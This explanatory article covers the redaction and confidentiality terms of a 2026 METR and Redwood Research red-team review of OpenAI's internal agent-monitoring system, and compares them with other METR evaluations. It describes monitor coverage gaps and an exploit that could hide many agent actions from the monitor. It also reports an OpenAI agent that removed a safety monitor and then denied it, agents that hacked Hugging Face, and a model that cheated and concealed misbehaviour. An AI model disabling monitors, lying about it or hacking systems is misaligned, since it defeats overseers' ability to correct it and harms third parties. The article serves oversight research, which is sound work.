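# Confidentiality and redaction terms of the 2026 METR and Redwood Research review of OpenAI

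## What did METR and Redwood Research review at OpenAI?

In July and August 2026, two outside researchers spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system it uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. One worked for METR and the other for Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI. They wrote a 61-page document for OpenAI's researchers and security staff (the internal report), and METR published a short account on its website on 22 October (the public summary). The terms of this work (the October review) let OpenAI remove anything it judged confidential or sensitive from the published text, and gave the evaluators no independent right to describe what it removed. These terms affect how much outsiders can conclude about the monitoring, because nearly everything the public knows about the test comes from the public summary.

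### The three organisations

OpenAI develops the GPT family of AI models. Its products include ChatGPT and Codex, an agent that writes and runs software. OpenAI's staff use similar agents in their work.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. For most of its history, METR measured what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to autonomous AI research. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might take actions no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. The October review is part of this newer work. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its funding comes mostly from donations and none comes from AI companies, though they give it significant free use of their models.

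Redwood Research does research on AI safety and security. According to its *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, it is particularly concerned with what could happen if powerful AI systems purposefully act against their developers' interests. The group introduced the research area of AI control, which looks for safeguards that hold up even when the model is working against them. Monitoring is one of the main safeguards of this kind, so testing OpenAI's monitor is close to Redwood's main work.

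### Internal agents and the systems that watch them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks people give it. It reads files, writes code, runs commands and looks at the results, often for many steps before a person checks on it. An internal agent is one that an AI developer runs for its own purposes. Developers increasingly use these agents for work including safety research and training new models, which requires access that no outside customer has.

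A misaligned model might abuse this access. The journalist Constantin (2026), in *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI’s agents could slip past its monitor*, explains misalignment as a model acting against its makers' intentions. Such a model might, for example, sabotage the research meant to show how dangerous it is. Constantin also mentions a report, published the day before the public summary, that an agent at OpenAI had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

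A misalignment monitoring system is the usual way to catch misbehavior by an AI agent. The agent's work leaves a transcript of what it read, wrote and ran. A second AI model, the monitor, reads the transcript and flags anything that looks like deception, sabotage or an attempt to get around a restriction. A person then examines the flagged passage, judges whether it is a real concern and decides what to do. This often happens after the agent has acted, so the system detects misbehavior more than it prevents it, and its usefulness depends a good deal on how soon the review takes place.

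OpenAI's monitoring system has grown more elaborate since the test. A week after the public summary appeared, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a layered system: probes that read signals inside the model, a model-based reviewer, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. Its stated aim is to let responders step in before an incident escalates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as one of several protections, along with alignment of the model itself, sandboxes (closed environments in which an agent can do little harm) and safeguards that block an action outright. Even if a flaw in the monitor lets an agent's action go unnoticed, the other protections may still prevent damage.

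OpenAI says it allows outside testing because third-party assessors add an independent layer to its own evaluations and protect it against self-confirmation. Its May 2026 post, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, also describes such evaluations as additional evidence for claims about what models can do and how well safety measures work.

The case for outside review is especially strong for a monitor, because an action that never reaches the monitor raises no flag. OpenAI would therefore see a quiet log whether its agents behaved well or behaved badly somewhere the monitor didn't cover. Someone has to go through the code to work out what the monitor misses, and it helps if that person didn't help write it, since the people who built the system may share its blind spots.

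Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), an article on a small site that follows incidents with AI agents, gives two figures that suggest what an outside check can add. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage. The outside evaluators later estimated that on the order of 10% of the eligible traffic from internal Codex agents had probably gone unmonitored between May and July. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, the two numbers may not count quite the same thing, and the evaluators' estimate is uncertain, since nobody had logged the data it needed. OpenAI's staff had also found the cause before the evaluators arrived, and they fixed it during the review.

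### Three weeks inside the company

David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research conducted the review from 21 July to 11 August 2026. It was an embedded assessment, meaning that they worked inside the company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they could read OpenAI's internal codebase, the monitor's prompts and configuration details, and internal documentation. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers from the monitoring, safety-systems and security teams.

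Constantin reports that the two worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and had an escort on site.

METR and Redwood Research mainly wanted to find out what fraction of the work done by OpenAI's agents the monitoring system covers, and whether an agent could, in principle, disable or get around that system. The second question explains the term "red-teaming" in their title, which means playing the attacker in order to find weaknesses first. The evaluators were looking for what an agent could do, and a weakness of that sort may exist for months without any agent using it. Their access was deep, but its limits kept them from checking whether any agent had exploited one of the gaps they found.

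Rein and Kaufman examined the system as it stood on and before 21 July, their first day. OpenAI was expanding it during those weeks, but they did not evaluate changes then in progress. The version they examined was three months old when the public summary came out, and Bot Mutiny quotes METR's caution that the exercise did not establish what the expanded system covers now. Citing the October review as a measure of OpenAI's monitoring in late 2026, whether to alarm or to reassure, is therefore a misuse of it.

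Some press coverage also confused the exercise with a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. News that OpenAI's agents had been behind the hack broke on the day the exercise began, which METR calls a coincidence. METR investigated the hack separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

METR called the October review a pilot of deep access for outside researchers and said it was not an effort to provide full public transparency about OpenAI's monitoring. The Reuters story in Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), also describes it as a trial of giving outsiders deep access to a company's internal systems. It is fair, then, to judge the review as a pilot of access, which succeeds if the outsiders get in, learn something the company did not know and tell the company.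 By that standard it seems to have gone well. How much the public learns is a separate matter, and METR had accepted in advance that it would be little. METR does not seem to regard the arrangement as a model for later reviews. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that the evaluators expect greater transparency in future exercises.

### The published result

The evaluators estimated that roughly 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic they measured was eligible for monitoring, including 99.2% of the traffic from internal Codex agents. They also found new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system. OpenAI has told METR that it has since patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim.

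The percentages cover only traffic that OpenAI's agents sent through the Responses API, the interface programs use to send requests to its models, and only traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5. "Eligible" means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor. Errors or overload could still keep some of it from getting there, so the share a monitor examined may have been lower. METR considered the wider range substantially uncertain in both directions. Almost all of the Codex traffic was eligible, so nearly all of the ineligible traffic must have come from other agents.

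The percentages do not cover all activity. Bot Mutiny notes that they exclude agents on an internal research service whose size METR could not determine. When the exercise began, the monitor also did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, although OpenAI told METR that it had monitored a subset of this training between March and June.

The monitor saw the full record of what the agent saw, with a few minor exceptions, and the information METR received suggested that the monitor failed on fewer than 0.2% of requests.

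In a brief, friendly public response, OpenAI told Reuters that the findings had helped strengthen its safeguards as it expanded the system, and that they would shape future work with METR and other outside evaluators. Its statement about patches covers only the vulnerabilities that affect production safeguards. The public summary doesn't show how many flaws fall outside that description or whether OpenAI has fixed those too. Nothing suggests that the statement is false, but it rests on the company's word alone, and the evaluators had stopped examining the system on 11 August.

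### NDAs, publication review and redaction

Three legal and editorial mechanisms determine what an evaluator can tell the public after a review like this one. They often occur together, and people easily confuse them.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids a party from revealing information it receives in confidence. An evaluator normally signs one before seeing anything, and it usually still applies after the work ends. With only an NDA, the evaluator has to judge which facts are confidential. A wrong guess can lead to a lawsuit, so cautious evaluators tend to leave things out.

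In publication review, a company reads an evaluator's text before release and can approve it or require changes, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess what it may publish. METR (2026) opened its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with a note on independence. METR said it had done the work under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post because METR had received sensitive information. OpenAI has also published some information about its confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers.

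Redaction is the removal of material from a document before a wider audience sees it, so one document can exist in several versions for different readers. A redaction may leave a mark, such as a black bar or a note that details are missing, or it may leave no trace. In the public summary, for example, readers learn that a certain vulnerability exists and that OpenAI removed the details. METR had also agreed beforehand to publish only a brief, high-level account, so much of the internal report would have stayed private even if OpenAI had redacted nothing.

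A hypothetical example may help distinguish NDAs, publication review and redaction rights. Suppose an evaluator learns that an internal tool has a flaw and wants to publish one sentence about it. If only an NDA applies, the evaluator must decide whether the sentence reveals a secret, and bears the risk of being wrong. Under publication review, the company reads the sentence first and can insist on a vaguer one. If the company has a right to redact, it can remove the tool's name or the whole sentence. The evaluator may then want to tell readers that information about a flaw was removed and that it matters to the conclusions. The evaluator can do this without the company's consent only if the agreement grants a separate right to describe redactions.

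## Who could see the full report, and who decided what was removed?

OpenAI's researchers and security staff received the full internal report. Everyone else, including the two organisations that employed the evaluators, got a version from which OpenAI could remove material. METR explained these terms in the public summary, and Bot Mutiny relayed them in detail three days later. Bot Mutiny quotes only one phrase of the terms, "in its sole discretion", and paraphrases the rest, so its wording is mostly a secondhand version of METR's description of the agreement. The agreement may contain definitions or exceptions that a blog post would leave out.

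### Three versions of the account

The findings exist in three written versions, each for a different group of readers.

| Readers | What they received | Who decided what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers and security staff | The internal report (61 pages) | The two evaluators, who wrote it |
| Leadership teams of METR and Redwood Research | A redacted version (38 pages) | OpenAI |
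| The public | The public summary (a short post on METR's website) | METR and OpenAI agreed in advance to keep it brief, and OpenAI could redact it |

The middle row is the surprising one. Rein's and Kaufman's own leaders read less of their report than OpenAI's security staff did.

The 23-page difference between the 61-page report and the 38-page version doesn't show that OpenAI withheld more than a third of the findings. Blacking out a sentence doesn't change the page count, so the 38 pages may also have gaps. The missing 23 pages could be a few long appendices of code or configuration settings, which METR's leaders might not need to follow the conclusions. One deleted line could also matter more than ten deleted pages if it showed how serious a flaw was.

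It is even harder to measure how much shorter the public summary is than the internal report, because the summary is a web post and has no pages. Bot Mutiny calls the post a small subset of the private report.

### The agreement to publish only a summary

METR agreed "up front", in Bot Mutiny's words, to publish only a brief, high-level account. The timing matters for how suspicious a reader should be. The evaluators had not yet found anything when METR accepted this limit, so the shortness of the public summary is no sign that the findings were bad. METR would have owed OpenAI the same brevity if the monitor had turned out to be flawless. (OpenAI may have had some idea of what was coming, since its staff had spotted one of the gaps before the exercise began.)

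This limit restricted how much METR could publish. As reported, it doesn't single out any topic, and METR presumably had a large say in which findings to include in the small space available.

### OpenAI's right to redact

OpenAI could also cut any passage that it judged, "in its sole discretion", to be confidential or sensitive. It could do this after reading what the evaluators had written, so a redaction, unlike the agreed brevity, could be a response to a particular finding.

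The clause allows passages to be removed on two grounds. "Confidential" is the narrower one and suggests information that OpenAI routinely keeps secret, such as its source code. "Sensitive" could cover much more. A working exploit is sensitive because someone might use it, but a company could also call an embarrassing statistic sensitive. The clause leaves the decision to OpenAI's discretion, so OpenAI didn't have to persuade METR or anyone else that a passage met either description. WPS News' *AI Catastrophe Watch* (2026), a commentary on the findings, likewise says OpenAI could remove what it "considered" confidential or sensitive.

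The reported terms gave METR no way to overrule OpenAI on redactions. METR could object, and the two sides may well have discussed particular passages. Its remaining leverage would have been to refuse to publish, which would have left the public without a report.

The public summary contains much that a company protecting its image would have wanted to remove, including several vulnerabilities and the estimate of how much Codex traffic had gone unmonitored. The Reuters story carried by Claims Journal had "Finds Flaws" in its headline. So OpenAI did not edit the account into a favourable one. This is evidence that OpenAI used this power with restraint, though it comes only from the passages that OpenAI left in.

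### No unilateral right to describe redactions

METR has had the right to describe redactions in some other engagements. In August, for example, it could say of its report on the Hugging Face hack that, apart from what it had noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". But in the October review, according to Bot Mutiny, METR had no unilateral right to describe what OpenAI redacted.

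The evaluators found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from being monitored. The public summary describes the exploit's effect and states that OpenAI redacted the details. Readers therefore know which finding the redaction affected and what kind of material was removed, and they can guess from the effect why that material matters.

The word "unilateral" probably explains this. METR could not describe redactions on its own authority, but it could if OpenAI agreed or at least chose not to strike the description. OpenAI could presumably have removed a sentence about a redaction if it judged it sensitive, as with any other sentence in the post.

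How much this helps depends on which descriptions OpenAI would approve. OpenAI could easily admit to redacting the exploit, because a company has an obvious reason to keep instructions for defeating its monitor off the internet. Admitting to a redaction with a weaker reason would be more awkward. The notice about the exploit shows that METR could describe a redaction with OpenAI's consent, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI made other redactions, or whether METR asked to mention them and OpenAI refused.

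### How the limits combine

As a made-up example of the three limits, suppose the internal report had ten findings. METR left two minor ones out of the public summary because it had agreed to be brief, and OpenAI removed two others as sensitive. Readers would see six findings and could not tell that four were missing, or why.

If METR had not agreed to publish only a summary, it could have added the two minor findings, but OpenAI would still have struck the other two. If OpenAI had lacked the right to redact, METR could have used its limited space for the two struck findings, perhaps in place of less important ones. If METR had held the right to describe redactions, readers would still have six findings, plus a sentence saying that OpenAI had removed two and how much they mattered to the conclusions. Because that sentence would not need any technical detail, the right to describe redactions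 looks like the easiest of the three things for a company worried about security to concede.

Press accounts tend not to distinguish between these limits. Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the public got only a summary, "with the possibility of removal of information deemed sensitive by the company". A reader could easily conclude that the account is short because OpenAI cut it, and would not learn that METR had no right to describe the cuts. Radar Digital also calls the exercise an audit, a stronger term than METR's "pilot".

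Cross separates the agreement to be brief from the right to redact, but then writes that the evaluators "could not independently disclose those redactions". Disclosing a redaction would normally mean revealing the removed material, which hardly any company would allow. METR made the narrower point that it could not, on its own, say what kind of thing was missing. Cross credits the phrase to Reuters, but the version of the Reuters story in Claims Journal doesn't mention redaction.

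Constantin correctly reports that OpenAI redacted the details of the exploit. In the next sentence, "It also hid the steps of the exploit itself", "it" refers to the exploit, not OpenAI. The exploit would have hidden its own steps from the monitor along with the agent's other actions, so the sentence doesn't describe a second redaction.

### What METR's endorsement covers

METR says that it endorses each finding it presents, which assures readers that it stands by the findings as they appear after OpenAI's redactions. This assurance matters because cuts can change the meaning of what remains. For example, if an evaluator writes that a monitor rarely fails except under heavy load, and the company removes the last four words, the remaining sentence is false.

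The endorsement covers each finding separately, so it does not guarantee that the published findings together give a fair picture. In the made-up case above, METR could honestly endorse all six published findings even if the two that OpenAI struck were the most serious of the ten.

METR's endorsement of its findings includes their caveats and doesn't make any finding stronger than METR worded it. For example, the monitor's low error rate comes from information that METR was shown, and METR says it found a simple exploit for two internal tools but did not validate it. The endorsement doesn't cover OpenAI's statement about patches, which METR only passed on.

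METR's leaders had the 38-page version of the report, so they could read whatever supporting evidence remained in it before the organisation put its name to the findings. For evidence that OpenAI had removed, they had to rely on Rein and Kaufman, unless the company let them see it some other way. An organisation can properly trust its own researcher, but METR's endorsement may rest on less internal review than readers would assume from its name on the post.

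Bot Mutiny attributes the endorsement to METR and doesn't mention a separate one from Redwood Research. Rein and Kaufman's post names two contributors, one of whom is Kaufman, who works for Redwood.

### Devices, an escort and the evaluators' colleagues

OpenAI also controlled what could leave the building, through the escort and the company devices that Constantin says "never left the premises". Under an NDA, OpenAI could only punish a leak after it happened, whereas keeping the laptop in the building made it hard to carry off a copy of a secret. This is an obvious precaution for a company opening its codebase to two outsiders, and it may have made such deep access easier to grant.

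The same precautions probably prevented the evaluators from keeping the logs, screenshots and working notes behind their findings, unless OpenAI released them. If someone disputed one of their estimates next year, Rein and Kaufman would need OpenAI's cooperation to recheck the data. Their employers have only the 38-page redacted version of the report, while OpenAI has the full internal version and the systems it describes.

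Neither Bot Mutiny nor Cross reports a rule about what the two evaluators could tell their colleagues in conversation. They probably had to keep the removed material from their own managers, because OpenAI would have had little reason to redact the 38-page version for METR's leaders if Rein could explain to them afterwards what was missing. It is also unclear whether those managers could share the 38 pages with the rest of their staff.

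This could matter if METR checks OpenAI's patches. Rein knows what the flaws were, but another METR employee might have to start from the redacted version or the public summary until OpenAI agreed to show them the rest.

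## How did the terms differ from those of METR's other reviews?

METR doesn't need permission to publish when it tests a model that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its past model evaluations since 2023. Three of them, all on Chinese models, involved no company, and METR did the other 12 in partnership with a developer. A partnership can give METR access to things the public cannot see, but the developer usually attaches conditions.

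The terms of METR's reviews have varied a lot, even between two reviews at OpenAI in the same weeks. They differ mainly in who receives the full text, who approves publication, whether METR may describe redactions, and what METR tells readers about them. Most of the restrictions in the October review had precedents in METR's earlier work, but METR had also obtained better terms elsewhere.

### OpenAI's approval in 2025

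OpenAI had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5, dated 7 August 2025, before METR could publish it. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, wrote on the forum LessWrong that METR had redacted details and specific language from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context around an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. Sato added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review by OpenAI was reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

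The list helps readers without revealing anything confidential. The checklist concerned assurances from OpenAI, and the strength of an assurance depends on its wording, so anyone relying on that part of the evaluation now knows that METR saw wording they cannot see. The missing reasoning extracts probably matter less, because they would mostly have let readers check METR's interpretation of the model's behaviour. But readers seem to have got the list only because somebody asked.

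Two months later, METR posted a review of the methods OpenAI used to test whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, to be dangerous. An NDA required METR to submit the post to OpenAI for review and approval. In a footnote, METR disclosed one material edit. OpenAI had asked it to remove a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier version, because OpenAI considers the content of pre-release drafts confidential.

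The footnote also shows that OpenAI's edit removed the comparison from METR's discussion of its request for clear criteria on when a model counts as highly capable, and therefore risky. This was the only one of METR's six most urgent recommendations that it did not class as implemented, so the edit affected its main remaining complaint. The published post still criticises OpenAI for not publishing its criteria or sharing its internal thresholds. Readers lost only the evidence of what had changed between the two drafts, and the footnote discloses that cut.

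### The March exercise at Anthropic

The closest precedent for the October review was at Anthropic, which also kept part of a METR employee's report from METR. David Rein, who later went to OpenAI, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems. Anthropic received a 26-page report. When METR announced the result on 26 March 2026, it said that only some of its staff had received a version of the report, and that this version was redacted.

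At first, the public got a few paragraphs with a general verdict but almost no detail. METR wrote that it was looking for ways to include more of the findings in later risk reports. It did so in May, and added the same passages to the March post. The passages quote Rein's private report at length, including several unflattering judgments of Anthropic. Square brackets and ellipses mark where the published wording differs from Rein's, but they don't show who wanted the changes or why.

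METR published these passages through its Frontier Risk Report, whose participants had to approve any non-public information about them, so Anthropic presumably agreed to their release. In the March post, METR didn't state what Anthropic removed from the 26 pages or explain whether METR had a right to disclose this. The Anthropic exercise was no clearer on that point than the October review, but it had the advantage of a follow-up publication. The 61 pages that Rein and Kaufman wrote for OpenAI could be published the same way if OpenAI approved.

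### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote one public report about all four.

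None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft as notice a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments. A company could keep out of the report a fact it had told METR in confidence, such as what share of its agents it monitored, but it could not block the whole report because it disliked METR's overall view of the industry. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

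A company could also leave the project without METR announcing it, as long as it had not yet approved any non-public information for the report. Readers therefore cannot tell whether another developer took part and then withdrew because it disliked where the work was heading. Such a withdrawal would leave a larger gap than most redactions could, because it would remove a whole company from the comparison.

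METR wrote in a redaction summary statement at the top of the report that, beyond what it had noted in the text, none of the participating companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. The word "important" makes the statement weaker than it may sound. METR explained that it noted only redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it described as a subjective call. Companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported key claims, and METR neither mentioned these individually nor qualified its statement. It also had a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction.

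For example, METR might base a conclusion on twenty incidents, and the companies might remove eight of them. If the other twelve are enough to support the conclusion, METR can truthfully publish a clean redaction summary statement, even though readers see less evidence than METR did. A clean statement rules out only cuts that METR thought would change what a reader should conclude, so the companies could still have made many others.

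Such a statement is still more useful than a reply on a forum because it appears at the top of the report, where every reader will see it, and because METR can qualify it when something important is missing. If METR could only publish the statement without qualifications, readers would learn nothing from it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the return of approval

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI again had to approve the post, so the terms of the Frontier Risk Report had not become a minimum for METR's later reviews. The post opened with the same note on independence that METR had used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

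A footnote to the June note gives the fullest account of this kind of approval. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and intellectual property and would not judge conclusions about safety or risk. METR reported that OpenAI's check had not changed METR's conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR could also freely publish any part of the evaluation that depended only on information public by then. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

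OpenAI could presumably have used that right to block at least part of METR's finding that the model tended to cheat and to conceal misbehaviour, because METR based the finding partly on incidents that OpenAI had shared privately. OpenAI did not block it, which suggests that it kept to the informal understanding. If OpenAI had broken that understanding, METR would have had grounds to complain but no contract to enforce.

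The reported terms of the October review were broader in that they allowed OpenAI to remove what it judged "sensitive" as well as what was confidential. No informal limit like the one in June has been reported.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. The 91-page report came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication, and their job did not include checking its claims.

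OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. According to METR, the company restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's handling of the incident and its plans to prevent another were also out of scope. The investigators had seven questions to answer. They could not run experiments on the model most involved in the attack, which OpenAI said was also unavailable to its own researchers.

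Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on site over three visits. The original plan was for two days at the end of July. In a first report to OpenAI, they raised questions about how the company had assembled its datasets, and OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August. In a second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them again for 15 and 16 August and supplied a broader set. It eventually gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The private reports seem to have prompted OpenAI to improve their access, which a single report at the end could not have done.

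OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work broadly, but it could redact any other non-public information. The two sides then tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. In the redaction summary statement, METR told readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. METR's account implies that if OpenAI had cut a major finding and rejected every description of the cut, METR could have qualified the statement to warn readers that something important was missing. The actual statement contained no such qualification.

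METR's right to describe redactions was limited because it could not choose the wording on its own, but the notices were still quite specific. For instance, the private report contained over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. METR paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can see which words are the agents' own. It also marked where OpenAI had removed part of one agent's name and some figures about the data.

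Besides redactions, OpenAI's feedback led the investigators to edit the Hugging Face report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR had written in June that OpenAI's review changed no conclusions or tone, but this time it wrote only that it stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

The investigation overlapped with the October review, as Rein and Kaufman were working inside OpenAI until 11 August. For part of that time, two teams from METR and Redwood Research were there under different terms, so the October review's stricter terms can't simply reflect what OpenAI was willing to accept that summer. Purpose may explain some of the difference, since METR intended the October review as a pilot of access and the Hugging Face report as a public account. Timing may also explain some of it, because the October review began on the day the public learned that OpenAI's agents were behind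 the hack. The two sides had therefore probably settled its terms before OpenAI came under pressure to explain itself.

### The examples Anthropic withheld

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports follow a different procedure. Anthropic writes a report on the risks from its models and publishes a redacted version. METR reads a fuller version and publishes its opinion. Anthropic can therefore remove material from both its own report and METR's review.

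Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could comment on what Anthropic had cut. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026), METR tried to indicate wherever non-public evidence had informed its conclusions. Some of that evidence came from five passages that Anthropic had cut from a public report.

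The review of 20 October 2026 covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. Anthropic made no redactions. After hearing from Anthropic, METR changed some wording and improved a piece of methodology but changed none of its conclusions.

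METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. But Jurkovic and colleagues reported that examples missing from the public risk report led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This sentence is unusually useful to readers. An outsider can't tell whether a company withheld an example for security or out of embarrassment, and might reasonably assume that the published examples are typical. METR had read the withheld examples and told the public that they made the monitoring look worse. Anyone who judged the monitoring from Anthropic's public report should now think less of it.

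The sentence leaves out how many examples there were and how bad they were, so the reader can't tell how much lower. It also contains nothing an attacker could use.

A redaction summary statement would not have revealed that the examples were missing. They were missing from Anthropic's own report, so METR could truthfully say that Anthropic had redacted nothing from the review. Anyone who read only that statement would have thought that nothing important was hidden.

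METR had no unilateral right to describe redactions in the OpenAI review, so Rein and Kaufman would have needed OpenAI's consent to publish an equivalent sentence. An example might be that the details OpenAI removed made its monitoring look weaker than the public summary suggests. Whether that is true is unknown.

METR had no firmer right at Anthropic on 20 October. The contract let Anthropic veto the whole review, so it could have struck the sentence about its examples, but it left the sentence in. Its readers were better informed as a result, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the criticism. An evaluator negotiating the next review would still be unwise to count on the same treatment. Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future. Anthropic had engaged them before it announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and they had less access than the announcement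 described.

### A right to describe redactions in November

METR's next review of the August risk report, published on 5 November, had better terms. Anthropic could still redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information, according to the opening notice of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR added that it had described every redaction important to its conclusions.

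Anthropic made heavier use of the right to redact than OpenAI did. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study published the same day, METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

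Readers of the companion study know that most of the best evidence was removed, by whom, and for what stated reason, so they can treat METR's conclusions as expert opinion that they mostly cannot check. However, METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

METR could also show how Anthropic's private risk report differed from the public one. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR needed Anthropic's permission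 to publish these details, because it had the right to disclose only that redactions existed and how they affected its findings.

METR linked this right to an approach to transparency it published on 14 October, two months after Rein and Kaufman finished their work at OpenAI.

### The terms side by side

| Review | Who got the full text | Who approved publication | Could METR describe redactions? | What METR said about them |
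|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR and OpenAI | OpenAI | No known right | An employee later listed three kinds of material |
| gpt-oss methodology (October 2025) | METR and OpenAI | OpenAI | No known right | OpenAI requested one material edit, to protect a confidential draft |
| Monitoring exercise at Anthropic (March 2026) | Rein and Anthropic; some METR staff got a redacted version | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing specific; METR published fuller findings in May |
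| Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) | METR; each company got a private report | METR; companies approved non-public facts | Yes, where METR judged them highly relevant | No important redactions beyond those noted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR and OpenAI | OpenAI | No known right | OpenAI's review changed no conclusions or tone |
| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | The investigators and OpenAI | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions | Yes, in wording agreed with OpenAI | No important redactions beyond those noted |
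| Anthropic risk report, misalignment (20 October 2026) | Everyone, as Anthropic redacted nothing from the review | Anthropic had a veto | Only with Anthropic's consent | Examples missing from Anthropic's own report made its monitoring look weaker |
| October review at OpenAI (22 October 2026) | The two evaluators and OpenAI; leaders of METR and Redwood Research got a redacted version | METR, subject to OpenAI's redactions | Only with OpenAI's consent | OpenAI removed the details of an exploit |
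| Anthropic risk report, automated R&D (5 November 2026) | METR and Anthropic | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | Yes, by right | METR described all redactions important to its conclusions |

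## What reasons does a company have to keep evaluators' findings confidential?

A company that lets outsiders read its code and internal documents has good reasons to check what they publish. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to see this material privately and share evidence and reasoned conclusions publicly. Companies also have other people's information, their own reputations and possible lawsuits to consider.

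Each of these reasons can justify removing some details from an evaluator's report. It is harder to justify forbidding the evaluator to say, in general terms, what kind of detail is missing. Suppose an evaluator wrote this about an imaginary company:

> The monitor does not read the work of agents that use Harbour, a tool that runs 4,000 jobs a day to train the company's next model. An engineer named Maria Lund switched off the monitoring in May to save money.

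The company could object to a different part of this finding for each of the four reasons.

### Security

An attacker who had broken into the company could use the name Harbour to find where to work unseen, and so could one of the company's own agents. Agents can often search the web, and developers train new models on text from the web, so a published weakness may reach the systems the monitor is meant to watch.

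Security is a strong reason to remove technical detail, and it explains why OpenAI redacted the details of the exploit from the public summary. But the reason weakens once the flaw is fixed. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software usually tells the owner privately, waits for a fix and then publishes. OpenAI might still want to withhold details of flaws it has patched, because people can learn from an old exploit how a system works and where to look for the next flaw.

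A general description of a vulnerability is rarely as dangerous as the steps to exploit it, and nobody can carry out an exploit just from reading that a company removed those steps. For example, METR's *Updates* page mentions that the evaluators found "a number of novel vulnerabilities" at OpenAI, and an attacker learns from this only that flaws existed.

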